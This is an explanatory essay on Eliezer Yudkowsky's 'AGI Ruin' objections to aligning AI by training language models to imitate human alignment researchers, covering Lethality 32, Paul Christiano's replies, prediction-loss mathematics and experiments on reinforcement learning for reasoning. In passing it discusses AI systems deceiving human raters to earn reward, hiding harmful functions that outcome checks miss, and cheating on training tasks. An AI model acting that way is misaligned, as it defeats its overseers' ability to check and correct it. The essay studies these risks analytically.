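# Objections in AGI Ruin to aligning AI by imitating human researchers

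## The proposal to imitate researchers and where AGI Ruin objects to it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue what their builders intend. Few people do it, and some of them fear that companies will build dangerous systems before this research is finished. Some plans would therefore have AI do much of the research. In the simplest version, developers train a model on a vast amount of human writing until it can continue almost any text roughly as the author would have. They then give it the opening of a piece of alignment research and have it continue as a competent researcher would. They run many copies, and people use what the copies write to make later, stronger systems safe. Each copy plays an imitated researcher, a character modelled on a human alignment researcher.

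The plan has two attractions. People who work on alignment generally want humanity to survive, so a close enough copy of one ought to want that too, or at least write what someone who wanted it would write. A model can also produce a page in seconds, work day and night, and run in as many copies as the available computers can hold, while a human researcher takes years to train and works on one thing at a time.

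### How a predictor writes

The training behind the plan is next-token prediction. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. Developers show the model a document up to some point, and the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the text so far is "The bridge collapsed because the". The model might give "cable" a probability of 0.5 and "wind" a probability of 0.05, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The developers then compare this with the token that the author really wrote. The penalty, called the prediction loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the author wrote "cable", the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If the author wrote "wind", it is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. Over a document of n tokens the penalties add up:

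loss = −[ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2 | token 1) + … + ln p(token n | all earlier tokens)]

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a low total penalty means that the model assigned a high probability to the whole document, including any results it reports. Training repeats this over an enormous number of documents, and at each step an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. This produces a predictor, a system that assigns probabilities to what a person will write.

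To generate text with a predictor, a program draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities (so "cable" comes up half the time), adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This is called sampling, and repeating it enough times produces a sentence or a monograph. The character is the person who seems to be speaking in the resulting text, and which character appears depends on the context. The probable continuations of a physics textbook's first page are the kind that physicists write, and they are very different from those of a teenager's diary. Conditioning means choosing a context to get a particular kind of continuation, and the plan uses it to make the character a researcher. For example, the developers might write a title page with a respected name, an abstract that announces a solved problem, and a date some years ahead, and then sample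 the text that follows.

An imitated researcher involves both a predictor and a character, which are easy to confuse. The predictor is what the developers trained, and the character exists only as a pattern in what the predictor predicts a certain sort of person would write. The hope about human motives is mainly a hope about the character, and much of the dispute is over whether the character's motives are evidence about the predictor.

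### The list and its standard of success

The objections come from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which he posted to the forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the breadth of ability that people have, will kill everyone if it is built on anything like the current path. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, had by his own count spent twenty-one years on the problem when he posted the list. In the first nine of its 43 numbered items, he argues that the problem is deadly and that nobody can sidestep it by building only weak systems. He goes through technical difficulties in the next 27, and in the last seven he argues that the research field is not up to them.

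Yudkowsky introduces *AGI Ruin* as a poorly organized list of individual rants. Zvi Mowshowitz (2022), responding the following week in *On AGI Ruin*, called it the definitive list of those "rants". Yudkowsky wrote the items to contradict the many reasons for optimism he had heard from different people, not as the steps of one proof.

Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that does its job with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he says that if anyone survives, somebody solved alignment. He does not require a proof of safety or an AI that shares exact human values. Meeting his standard is still difficult because the system must be able to perform a pivotal act, his term for one large action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run AI. He does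 not advocate this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required. Time is also limited, because he expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. The builders also get only one try at the dangerous level, since a failure there would leave nobody alive to try again.

Imitated researchers would face this standard indirectly. Their research would have to be good enough, and come soon enough, for people to build a system that can perform a pivotal act, such as burning chips, and leave survivors. Even a large number of competent papers might fall well short of that.

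Yudkowsky concedes that none of the difficulties is impossible in principle. He thinks that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that really work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Supporters of the plan can use this concession. One obvious approach is to condition a predictor on the title page of such a textbook. Another is to run imitated researchers at a hundred times human speed, which would fit a century of thinking into a year. But the century in *AGI Ruin* includes unlimited retries, which producing text faster does not provide.

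Imitation also seems to avoid several of the technical items. Many of these concern reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for results instead of for matching human examples. Yudkowsky points out that a system can earn such a reward by deceiving the people who give it, and that human raters make systematic errors, which the system will learn. Imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce recorded human behaviour, has no rater to fool. This advantage shrinks when developers combine the two methods, as they do for today's commercial assistants, which are trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement. Further reinforcement weakens the argument that a model only does what a person would do.

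Item 16, one of the technical items, however, applies fully to imitation. Yudkowsky argues there that training hard on an exact loss function does not produce a system that keeps pursuing that loss function in new environments. His example is human evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness but produced people who use contraception. The argument also covers prediction loss, so a model can predict very well without our knowing what it would do in situations unlike its training, if it came to pursue anything.

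### The objection in four claims

Yudkowsky doesn't mention imitating researchers in any numbered item of AGI Ruin, but two passages come close. At the start of the technical part, he mocks the idea of training a giant network on a dataset of agents doing nice things, adding computing power and expecting an aligned AGI. In Lethality 32, he argues that a powerful system probably cannot be trained entirely by imitating human words. He placed that item under a heading about interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside a model, so even there a plan for automating research was not his main target.

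In item 5 of AGI Ruin, Yudkowsky says people keep asking him why we don't use AIs only to do some particular thing that seems safe. He almost always answers either that the thing takes powerful cognition that is not safe by default, or that doing it will not stop somebody else from destroying the world six months later. These general answers suggest the outline of an objection to using AIs only to write alignment research.

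One reader of AGI Ruin suggested simulating a group of human-level scientists who would design nanobots and check one another's work. Another reader answered that people would still have to build and release the nanobots, and could trust the design only if they understood it themselves or had already aligned the simulation. Yudkowsky made a less directly relevant reply to a different reader, who had argued that people can check a plan they could not have invented. He told that reader to name an actual pivotal act that only an AI could devise and that people could verify without being fooled.

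The objection to imitated researchers is therefore a reconstruction made up of four claims. Yudkowsky made some of them outright in 2022 and others only later or only in part.

1. Words omit most of thought. This is explicit in 2022. In Lethality 32 Yudkowsky writes that "Words only trace our real thoughts", and that what lies beneath them cannot go into any dataset. A published proof, for instance, seldom records how its author came to distrust the five approaches that failed. A model trained on proofs would have to get that from somewhere else.

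2. Predicting people well may take more than human ability. In 2022 this is present only as an exception inside Lethality 32, for a system strong enough to contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans". Yudkowsky spelled it out in his 2023 essay "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators". An author has only to write a text, while a predictor has to anticipate it, and the training does not stop rewarding improvement once the model is as able as the author.

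3. The predictor is not the person it predicts. Yudkowsky states a version of this in 2022. He ends Lethality 32 by saying that a system which works by figuring people out no longer really works as imitative human thought, and in item 33 he calls AI cognition "utterly alien", with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, as his example. The 2023 essay turns the difference between predicting and imitating into its main point. If the claim is right, then a kindly character is weak evidence about the system that produces it.

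4. Faithful imitation brings no superhuman insight. No sentence in *AGI Ruin* puts it this way, though the premises are all there. Yudkowsky holds in item 7 that a pivotal act calls for a system that can do things people could not figure out for themselves. In items 28 to 30 he denies that people could make up the difference by inspecting what a stronger system proposes. In items 38 to 41 he describes the ability to do core alignment work as so rare that the field mostly lacks it, and cannot recognise real progress either. From this it seems to follow that a faithful copy of the field would be a copy of people who have not solved the problem. The inference is a natural one, but Yudkowsky should get credit only for the premises.

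These claims point to different outcomes. An imitation will be less capable than the researcher if words omit most of thought, but a sufficiently trained model will be more capable if prediction requires more than human ability. Lethality 32 covers both cases: a system trained on words stays weak unless it becomes strong by modelling people from the outside, in which case its strength no longer comes from thinking as they do. Supporters of the plan need a model between these two, capable enough to do real research and human enough in its workings to trust.

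The fourth claim, about insight, is that even a perfect imitation of researchers would not be enough. The other three give reasons to doubt that the imitation would be perfect. An objector can consistently hold all four because the fourth only concerns what would follow if imitation succeeded. Evidence that imitation works well would therefore weaken the first claim but not the fourth. Neither a model's success at sounding like a researcher nor a single mediocre imitation would settle the whole objection.

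The force of the objection also depends on what the plan is meant to achieve. Yudkowsky wrote of a "powerful system" trained "entirely" on imitation, and he judged this "hard and probably impossible", so he left room for systems that are weaker or that learn partly in other ways. Lethality 32, read literally, does not cover developers who add reinforcement learning, but these developers lose some of their argument from human motives. The claim about insight depends heavily on the pivotal act. Someone who thinks that a great deal of ordinary research will solve alignment, or that the world has more time than Yudkowsky allows, can agree that the copies would be no cleverer than the people they imitate and still want a hundred thousand of them.

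## Whether human thought can be learned from human words

A plan to train a model on researchers' writing assumes that the writing contains enough of their thinking for the model to learn it. Yudkowsky denies this in Lethality 32 of *AGI Ruin*. The item is five sentences long, and readers have interpreted it in quite different ways.

### Lethality 32, clause by clause

Yudkowsky starts by claiming that human thinking exposes only an outer layer, and exposes even that layer only in part. Words are a partial trace of the thinking behind them. A chess player, for example, can give a reason for moving her bishop, but she can't report how thirty other legal moves dropped out of consideration before she looked at any of them.

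Yudkowsky then says that words are not an "AGI-complete" representation of data. The term echoes computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if a method for solving it would also solve every other problem in the class. He does not define "AGI-complete", but he presumably means that a generally intelligent system could not do all of its thinking in words, so a collection of words leaves out something such a system needs.

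Yudkowsky argues that the lower parts of thought are not available for "direct imitation learning" and that nobody can put them in a dataset. He extends this from words to anything else that people can read or follow. The argument therefore still applies if a developer adds diagrams, lecture videos or recordings of mathematicians thinking aloud, since these too contain only what people managed to express.

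AGI Ruin therefore concludes that imitation alone probably cannot produce a powerful system, unless that system can contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans". A system trained this way would be either weak, or powerful for some reason other than thinking as people do.

The claim that a strong predictor would stop thinking like a person needs its own evidence. The other half of the dilemma, that a system trained on words stays weak, is easier to test because developers have since trained many such systems.

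The argument for weakness has a gap, because a learner can sometimes infer what its data leave out. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out where Neptune must be from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, without any observation he knew to be of Neptune. So even if no dataset contains the lower parts of thought, a learner might infer some of them. Yudkowsky allows for this, which is why he says "direct" and adds the exception. But he then has to rule out a model that infers enough of the hidden steps to do real research and still carries them out in roughly the human way, and he gives no argument for that in the item.

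### A proof and the work behind it

A short proof shows how much of a person's thinking can be missing from what they write. The theorem is that, for any length, there is a run of that many consecutive whole numbers with no primes in it. A textbook can prove it in three lines. For a run of k numbers, let N = (k+1)!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k+1. Then N+2 is divisible by 2, N+3 is divisible by 3, and so on up to N+(k+1), which is divisible by k+1. If k is 5, N is 720, and 722, 723, 724, 725 and 726 are divisible by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

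Suppose the author found this slowly. She began with a table of primes, noticed prime-free runs from 24 to 28, from 90 to 96 and from 114 to 126, and spent an hour looking for a rule about where such runs begin. She then noticed that primes become rarer, so the gaps must widen on average, but to prove this she needed a theorem about how rare they become. Eventually she felt she was wasting time looking for a run when she could build one. She wanted 2 to divide one number, 3 to divide the next and 4 to divide the one after. Any N that is a multiple of all these divisors would work, and the factorial is the easiest to write down.

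| What the author did | What the published proof contains | Where else a learner might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a rule in tables of primes | Nothing | A student's question on a forum |
| Tried to argue from the rarity of primes | Nothing | Textbooks, as a different and harder proof |
| Began to feel that the search was going nowhere | Nothing | Almost nowhere |
| Decided to build a run instead of finding one | Only the result of the decision | Books of advice on solving problems |
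| Chose the factorial | The choice without the reason | Lecture notes that explain the proof |

A model trained on a large part of the internet would learn more of this than it could from the published proof alone, because people also write forum posts, lecture notes and complaints about failed approaches. The part a researcher most needs, the feeling that an approach is going nowhere, is harder to find in any of them.

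In item 39, Yudkowsky says that the ability to notice lethal difficulties in alignment without someone else pointing them out is opaque to him, and that he doesn't know how to train it into other people. If attentive human readers haven't picked up the skill from his writing, a model trained on the same writing seems unlikely to learn it either. The comparison is loose, though, because a person reads an essay once or twice and isn't tested on predicting each next word, as a model is during training.

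Next-token prediction does make that check. Just after "let N =" in the proof, a model that can't predict where the proof is going might give the factorial a probability of 0.01, for a loss of about 4.6. A model that has inferred that N must be a multiple of every number up to k+1 might give it 0.5, for a loss of about 0.7. Reconstructing a thought that the author never wrote down would thus reduce the loss by about 3.9. Memorising the proof would reduce it just as much, so a low loss on famous theorems is weak evidence that a model has reconstructed the reasoning. Memory helps much less on unfamiliar proofs. Training therefore pushes a model towards recovering the missing steps, though it may not succeed, and the steps the model recovers may not resemble the author's.

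Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a modest real example in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He recalled giving an early language model a list of house prices and floor areas, which the model continued by, in effect, fitting a line to the numbers. By his account it did this rather badly, but the list was new to it, so it had no answer to copy. Training on text had given it something like a procedure for continuing the pattern.

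### Christiano's even odds

The best-known reply to Yudkowsky came later in June 2022 from Paul Christiano, who then ran the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* lists nineteen agreements and twenty-seven disagreements, and he warns that he mostly states the disagreements without arguing for them. He thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that no current plan for aligning them is likely to work without a lot of iteration. On Lethality 32, he objects mainly to Yudkowsky's confidence.

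In point 20, Christiano considered it fairly plausible, but "not at all obvious", that too much human thinking happens under the surface for imitation to yield powerful systems. He took the previous five years of progress in language models as significant evidence against it. He thought there was roughly a 50-50 chance that training AI to imitate human thought would be economically competitive when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Competitive means roughly that a developer who relied on imitation could keep up with rivals who did not.

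This differs slightly from the claim Yudkowsky denied, because a system could compete in the market and still be far too weak for a pivotal act. Christiano rejects the pivotal-act standard elsewhere in his reply, so he and Yudkowsky are partly estimating the odds of different events.

Christiano also says that there are plenty of techniques between copying individual steps of reasoning and optimizing a system purely for outcomes. He does not list them in point 20, but, for example, people could judge each step of a model's reasoning and reward the good ones, even if no human had ever written such a step. His point 15 suggests another technique, since he expects early transformative systems to train on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those abilities in large collaborative projects.

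In the first half of point 22, Christiano suggests that AI systems may learn much of how to think by predicting humans, even if language is a "uselessly shallow shadow" of human thought, because the feedback comes so quickly. If a developer trains a model on a 2,000-token argument by rewarding only the final result, the model gets one score, which doesn't identify which of the 2,000 choices was the mistake. With next-token prediction, the model gets 2,000 corrections, one for each choice. The difference is much greater for a research project that takes a year.

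Christiano can therefore grant everything Yudkowsky says about words and still reject his conclusion. Even if words are a poor record of thinking, predicting them might help a system learn to think. In the proof about prime-free runs, for example, the text omits the reason for choosing the factorial, but a model that has to predict the choice benefits from finding that reason.

But a model that learns to think through this exercise may have moved towards Yudkowsky's exception, a system that becomes powerful by figuring people out. In his list of agreements, Christiano concedes that an AI trained on examples of what he would do if he were trying to be nice would be more likely to imitate the physical process that produced the examples than to absorb a general habit of niceness. He argues with some conviction that imitation-trained systems can be capable, but he is much less confident that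 they would have good character.

Supporters of imitating researchers also have reason to be careful about citing Christiano's even odds. He says in point 21 that imitation isn't part of his central hopes for alignment. In a footnote, he worries that automated human-style science may be much less efficient than letting a training algorithm find opaque models of the world. If so, imitation would lose the competition he gave it an even chance of surviving.

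### What other readers made of the item

Other early replies mostly just stated agreement or disagreement. One commenter on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* had privately listed objections to *AGI Ruin* before Christiano published his, and found that both lists rejected the argument against imitating human thought. Another generally agreed with Christiano's claims and listed some exceptions, but point 20 was not among them. Neither gave reasons. Mowshowitz took the opposite side in *On AGI Ruin*, accepting all of Lethality 32 except perhaps the last clause, because figuring out other people is also part of human thought.

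A more useful exchange took place in the comments on *AGI Ruin*. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who posts as evhub, claimed that he, Christiano, Richard Ngo or Scott Garrabrant had already written about every core technical idea in the list. To test this claim, he drew item numbers at random. One was 32, which he matched to a passage in his earlier overview of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI.

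In that passage Hubinger left open whether powerful systems need reinforcement learning. He thought the answer probably depended on whether developers have to explicitly train agency, roughly the ability to pursue goals by acting. He argued that even a system that needs agency might get it by imitating a person who has it. He expected that, with better methods for learning from few examples, imitation of human language, including embedded images and video, would be competitive at highly cognitive tasks such as general decision-making. He did not expect the same for fine motor control.

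Hubinger's division of tasks fits Yudkowsky's picture better than one might expect. People are bad at describing a tennis serve, so their words should carry the least information about motor skills. Research belongs with the tasks Hubinger was hopeful about if it is mostly explicit reasoning, but it has more in common with the tennis serve if it depends on trained hunches about which approach will fail.

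Another reader replied that Hubinger's passage missed the point of the item. This reader took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI able to model human text at a human level must be doing something on a par with human thought, so strong imitation requires dangerous cognition. The item contains both this claim about danger and the claim about ability that Hubinger answered, one in each half of the dilemma, and a reply to one does not answer the other.

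### From pure imitation to reinforcement learning

Developers did not wait for this argument to be settled. They still begin with next-token prediction on an enormous body of mostly human text, a stage they call pretraining. They then add reinforcement learning, and since OpenAI released its model o1 in late 2024 a large part of this has concerned reasoning. The developers give the model a problem with an answer that a program can check, such as a competition question in mathematics. The model writes a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that comes before its answer, and does this many times over for the same problem. A program marks each attempt, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model, in the simplest version by

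change ∝ (reward − average reward) × gradient of [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2 | token 1) + …]

The bracket is the same sum of logarithms as in the prediction loss, with the sign reversed, so its gradient is the direction of adjustment that would make the text more probable. Pretraining makes all of the human-written text more probable, whereas here the model writes the text and the algorithm makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so. Training can therefore strengthen a useful habit of thought that no person ever wrote down, as long as the model sometimes produces it by chance and it leads to right answers. The dataset no longer has to contain the missing parts of human thought, because the model can develop substitutes by trial and error.

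Someone who accepts Lethality 32 can take this as support. The companies with the most text and computing power added reinforcement learning to imitation, which Yudkowsky's wording allows for. If words alone had been enough, these companies could have avoided the work and the billions of dollars that now go into building tasks for reinforcement learning.

Someone on Christiano's side can point out that reinforcement needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and that in practice developers get one by training it on human words. If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average, so the difference in the formula is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that starts from random numbers would produce gibberish and would practically never solve a competition problem.

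The underlying disagreement is about how much each stage contributes, and people who follow the field closely haven't settled it. In a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, one participant argued that most of current models' broad ability came from pretraining, and that the gains since 2024 came mainly from specialised reinforcement learning that does not carry over well to other tasks. Another participant thought a wide variety of tasks is needed for progress on any one of them. A third had thought reinforcement learning on reasoning might carry over widely to other tasks. It seemed to carry over little in OpenAI's o1 and o3, which did not surprise this participant much but led them to a slightly later forecast for advanced AI. Amodei, in the same interview with Patel, expected reinforcement learning to produce breadth, as pretraining had, once the range of tasks was large enough.

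### Human-written reasoning against model-written reasoning

Experiments can test Yudkowsky's claim more directly by training copies of the same model on reasoning from different writers. If words omit most of thought, then solutions worked out by people should be poor teaching material, and a model might learn better from reasoning that spells out more.

Avi Singh, John Co-Reyes, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues (2023) ran an early comparison of this kind in *Beyond Human Data*, using Google's PaLM 2 models. They had a model write solutions to mathematics and programming problems, kept those whose answers passed an automatic check, trained the model on them, and repeated the cycle a few times. The resulting model clearly outperformed one trained only on the human-written solutions. Part of the gain may come from quantity, since a model can write many solutions to a problem for which the dataset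 has only one human solution.

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), Wei Du and colleagues lightly trained Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model with no special training in long reasoning. They used just 20 long chains of thought from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model built for reasoning. The trained model outperformed Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a model more than twice its size and specialised for mathematics. They then tried chains of thought written by human annotators and by models not built for reasoning, which they improved with several rounds of editing and guidance on structure. Neither kind worked as well as the 20 examples from QwQ.

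The failure of the human examples is about as close as anyone has come to testing the first sentences of Lethality 32. The annotators tried to write out their reasoning in full but still left out something useful. Du and colleagues suspect that expert reasoning has hidden qualities that are hard to reproduce, though they remain hopeful about small, carefully chosen sets of human examples.

The success of the other examples is a problem for Yudkowsky's argument. Twenty documents can't teach a model mathematics. They can at most bring out abilities it had already acquired in pretraining, from largely human text. Style might also explain the gap between the two sets. QwQ and the model being trained belong to the same family, so QwQ's examples may have been written in a style that was easy for that model to adopt. An annotator's prose might do worse for that reason even if it left out nothing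 important.

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that it had trained R1-Zero, a version of its R1 model, by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its chains of thought also became hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, and for the main R1 model the researchers added thousands of readable examples at the start of training. This slightly supports Yudkowsky's remark about representation, because the reasoning began to drift away from ordinary human prose when the reward depended on answers and hardly at all on resembling a human author.

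In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of the 71% was already present before reinforcement by giving models many attempts at each problem. The models trained by reinforcement did better with one attempt, but with a large number of attempts the original models solved more of the problems at least once. This suggests that reinforcement mostly made good reasoning more frequent, and that a model trained to predict text could already produce it. Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) disputed that in *ProRL*, where longer reinforcement training produced solutions to some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt.

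Together, these experiments seem to weaken the strong reading of Lethality 32, on which words record too little of human thought to teach much thinking. They leave a weaker reading mostly intact, on which words teach a good deal of thinking, but unreliably, and making it dependable takes something other than human examples. All the experiments use problems with checkable answers, a category that would include the proof about prime-free runs but not a hunch about which research programme is doomed.

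### The item four years later

A LessWrong member who is not an alignment researcher reappraised *AGI Ruin* item by item in 2026 but did not grade Lethality 32. The reviewer had grown frustrated with vague words such as "powerful", cut a sharper remark from an earlier draft, and left readers to decide whether Yudkowsky should lose points in light of current models. This hinted fairly clearly that he should, but two commenters pushed back. One asked whether today's models aren't trained on more than imitation. The other read the item as a warning against systems that purely imitate people, an approach that got more research attention in 2022, and said that current language models are obviously no longer of that kind.

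The commenters are right that the item's wording covers only systems trained entirely on imitation. But read that way, the item is much less informative, because it is an objection to a method that the leading developers no longer use by itself and has little bearing on the mixture they use now. Christiano made a similar complaint in 2022. He couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky should lose credit over imitation, though he suspected so, and asked him to state predictions that later events could test.

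The discussion under the reappraisal turned to which parts of alignment research can be checked, which matters a great deal for AIs that imitate researchers. One commenter argued that companies have no idea how to make an AI good at alignment research, because reinforcement works best where solutions are easy to verify, and solutions to conceptual problems are not. The reviewer answered that developers can already set up training tasks for some of the work, such as catching models that cheat or predicting how another model will behave. They could both be right about different parts of the job. Where a program can mark the answer, a model can use trial and error to make up for what researchers never wrote down. Lethality 32 still mostly applies to judging whether an alignment method would fail in a system that nobody has built yet, because there the model has little to go on except what researchers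 have written.

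## Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Even if researchers' writing leaves out much of their thinking, predicting that writing exactly might take more ability than the researchers have. Yudkowsky raised this worry four years before *AGI Ruin*, about Christiano's capability amplification plan. In this plan, developers train an AI to imitate a person thinking about a question for a short time, such as a day. They combine many copies of the AI into an organisation that can answer harder questions than one copy could, train a new AI to imitate the organisation, and repeat.

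In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) saw one big advantage in imitating humans, which is that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy as that person. Training for results gives no such assurance. If developers reward an AI for writing a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, and check only that it solves the cube, they would miss that the program could also use the computer's memory to transmit mobile-phone signals. A faithful copy of an honest programmer wouldn't add a hidden function like that.

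Yudkowsky objected to the word "exact" because he thought it obvious that "exact imitation is a bigger ask than superior capability". It is harder to build a Go program whose games a scholar can't tell from those of Shuusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese master, than to build one that beats him. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI able to imitate people perfectly would have to be a superintelligence. Its builders would then have a dangerous system before they had any safe researchers.

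A less exact copy would need less ability, but its safety depends largely on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with a copy that was exactly like Christiano but five IQ points duller. He was much less comfortable with one that people couldn't tell from a human, because it could have any harmful property that people can't detect. Christiano wrote "Totally agree" under the argument about exactness and added that he therefore didn't rely on perfect imitation. He hoped to train imitations that make many mistakes but don't pursue harmful ends, and to have smarter systems oversee them.

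In 2022 Christiano returned to Yudkowsky's remark that it was "a pretty huge ask" for an AI to imitate people well enough to keep their intelligence and their goodness. He thought progress in language models had made this view look much worse than in 2018. It seemed to him that inexact imitations would do useful work and broadly agree with people about what one should do. He also found it quite plausible that they would arrive well before any system so powerful that it imitates people only as a means to something else. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the view didn't look much worse to him yet. He doubted that a group of harmless reasoners could reach the hardest insights without the group becoming dangerous.

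Christiano's evidence is about rough copies, which turned out to be useful early, so it doesn't count against the claim that a flawless copy would take more than human ability. The practical difficulty for a plan that relies on imitated researchers is knowing how rough a copy can be and still do useful alignment research. Developers can't train up to that point and assume the copy will stop improving, because next-token prediction keeps rewarding more accurate predictions.

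### What the loss still rewards

Yudkowsky made the general argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, posted on 8 April 2023. He uses "GPT" for language models in general, not only OpenAI's. He was answering people who thought a model trained on human text couldn't become smarter than the people who wrote it. He asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting all the text on the internet, one word at a time, and to consider whether this task ever requires more than human intelligence.

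The formula for the loss explains why it doesn't. Take a context c, such as the first half of a page. Let p(x | c) be the true probability that the token x comes next, and q(x | c) the probability that the model gives it. The model's average loss in that context is

−Σ p(x | c) ln q(x | c) = −Σ p(x | c) ln p(x | c) + Σ p(x | c) ln [p(x | c) / q(x | c)]

where each sum runs over every possible next token. The first term on the right is the entropy, the uncertainty left over for a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match exactly. In short:

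average loss = entropy + divergence

Suppose that 60% of authors who write "The bridge collapsed because the" continue with "cable" and 40% with "wind". The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to "cable" and 0.1 to "wind" has an average loss of about 0.98, so its divergence is about 0.31. Training can remove this divergence, but it can't lower the average loss below the entropy.

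Neither term of the loss depends on human ability. A person guessing the next word would also have some divergence, probably a lot, and a model that only matched the person could still reduce its loss by that amount. Training rewards improvement until the model's probabilities are right, whatever level of ability that requires.

Entropy also doesn't measure how hard the next part of a text is to work out. If the context determines what comes next, the entropy is zero, even if finding the answer would take a million years of computing. All of the loss is then divergence, which a better predictor could in principle remove.

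### Primes, hashes and invented words

Yudkowsky's first example is a list of products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. To add a line, a writer picks 89 and 97, multiplies them, and writes "8633 = 89 × 97". The predictor reads from left to right, so it has to factor 8633 to be sure of what follows. The simplest method is to try dividing by each prime in order, which takes 24 divisions because 89 is the twenty-fourth prime, while the writer needed only one multiplication.

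A predictor that can't factor can still rule out 2, 3 and 5 by looking at the digits of 8633. That leaves 21 primes below its square root. If the list always gives the smaller prime first and the predictor treats these 21 as equally likely, its loss on that prime is ln 21, or about 3.0. Factoring would bring this close to zero. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but no publicly known method lets ordinary computers factor the product in a human lifetime. Yudkowsky says GPT obviously won't manage this for large primes, but he uses the example to illustrate that a predictor can need more intelligence than whatever produced the text.

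If the writer had put the product last, as in "89 × 97 = 8633", the predictor would only have had to multiply. The line contains the same information in either order, so a predictor with unlimited computing power would do equally well on both. The order matters a lot for a real predictor, whose computing power is limited. Researchers often state a result before the work that led to it. An abstract, for instance, may open with a result that took two years to reach.

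Hash functions create an even harder case for a predictor. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, and is designed to be easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A person can write a sentence, compute its hash, and post the hash followed by the sentence. Unless the sentence is easy to guess, a predictor given the hash first would have to reverse the function to know which sentence follows.

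Yudkowsky contrasts this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces examples and a second learns to tell them from real ones. Like the person, the first network could choose a sentence, compute its hash, and present the hash before the sentence. It only needs to produce a believable pair, whereas a predictor has to assign high probability to the pair that somebody actually posted.

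Ordinary writing can pose the same kind of problem. Scientists writing a results section only have to report what happened, but a predictor that has read no further than the methods has to predict how the experiment came out. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, gives the example of an interview in which a physics professor thinks silently about a student's question before answering. The predictor has to anticipate the answer without seeing that thinking. It also has little time, since Yudkowsky estimates that GPT-4 has something like 200 sequential steps to predict each token, while people may spend hours or days on a text.

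In perhaps his simplest example, Yudkowsky imagines that somebody asks you to make up random words and you say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." A mind well beyond any GPT of the time hears the first three words, has perhaps read your entire social media history, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. Measured in bits, using logarithms to base 2, its loss on that word is −log₂ 0.2, or about 2.3. A predictor that expected five random letters would give "mongo" a probability of 1/26⁵, about one in 11.9 million, for a loss of 23.5 bits. An ordinary language model would probably land somewhere in between, because invented words follow familiar sound patterns. To do about 21 bits better than the random-letter predictor, the imagined mind has to use what it knows about you to predict the word, which you didn't have to do when you made it up.

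Unlike the factoring example, the nonsense-word example needs an assumption about people. The number 8633 determines its own factors, but nobody knows how far your old posts determine your next nonsense word. If they have almost no bearing on it, most of the 21 bits are entropy that no amount of intelligence will remove.

### Three hidden states and infinitely many beliefs

Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, has a precise version of the claim that predicting a text takes more than producing it. It treats a source of text as a machine that moves between hidden states and writes a symbol at each move. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the theory with a source that writes 0, then 1, then a random digit, repeating forever. This source has three states, one for each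 position in the cycle, and only has to keep track of which one it is in.

A predictor that starts reading partway through may have the exact rule but not the source's current state. It has to keep a probability for each state, called its belief, and update it after every digit. If the digits are 1, 0 and 1, the belief changes as follows.

| Digits seen | Fixed 0 comes next | Fixed 1 comes next | Random digit comes next | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
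|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

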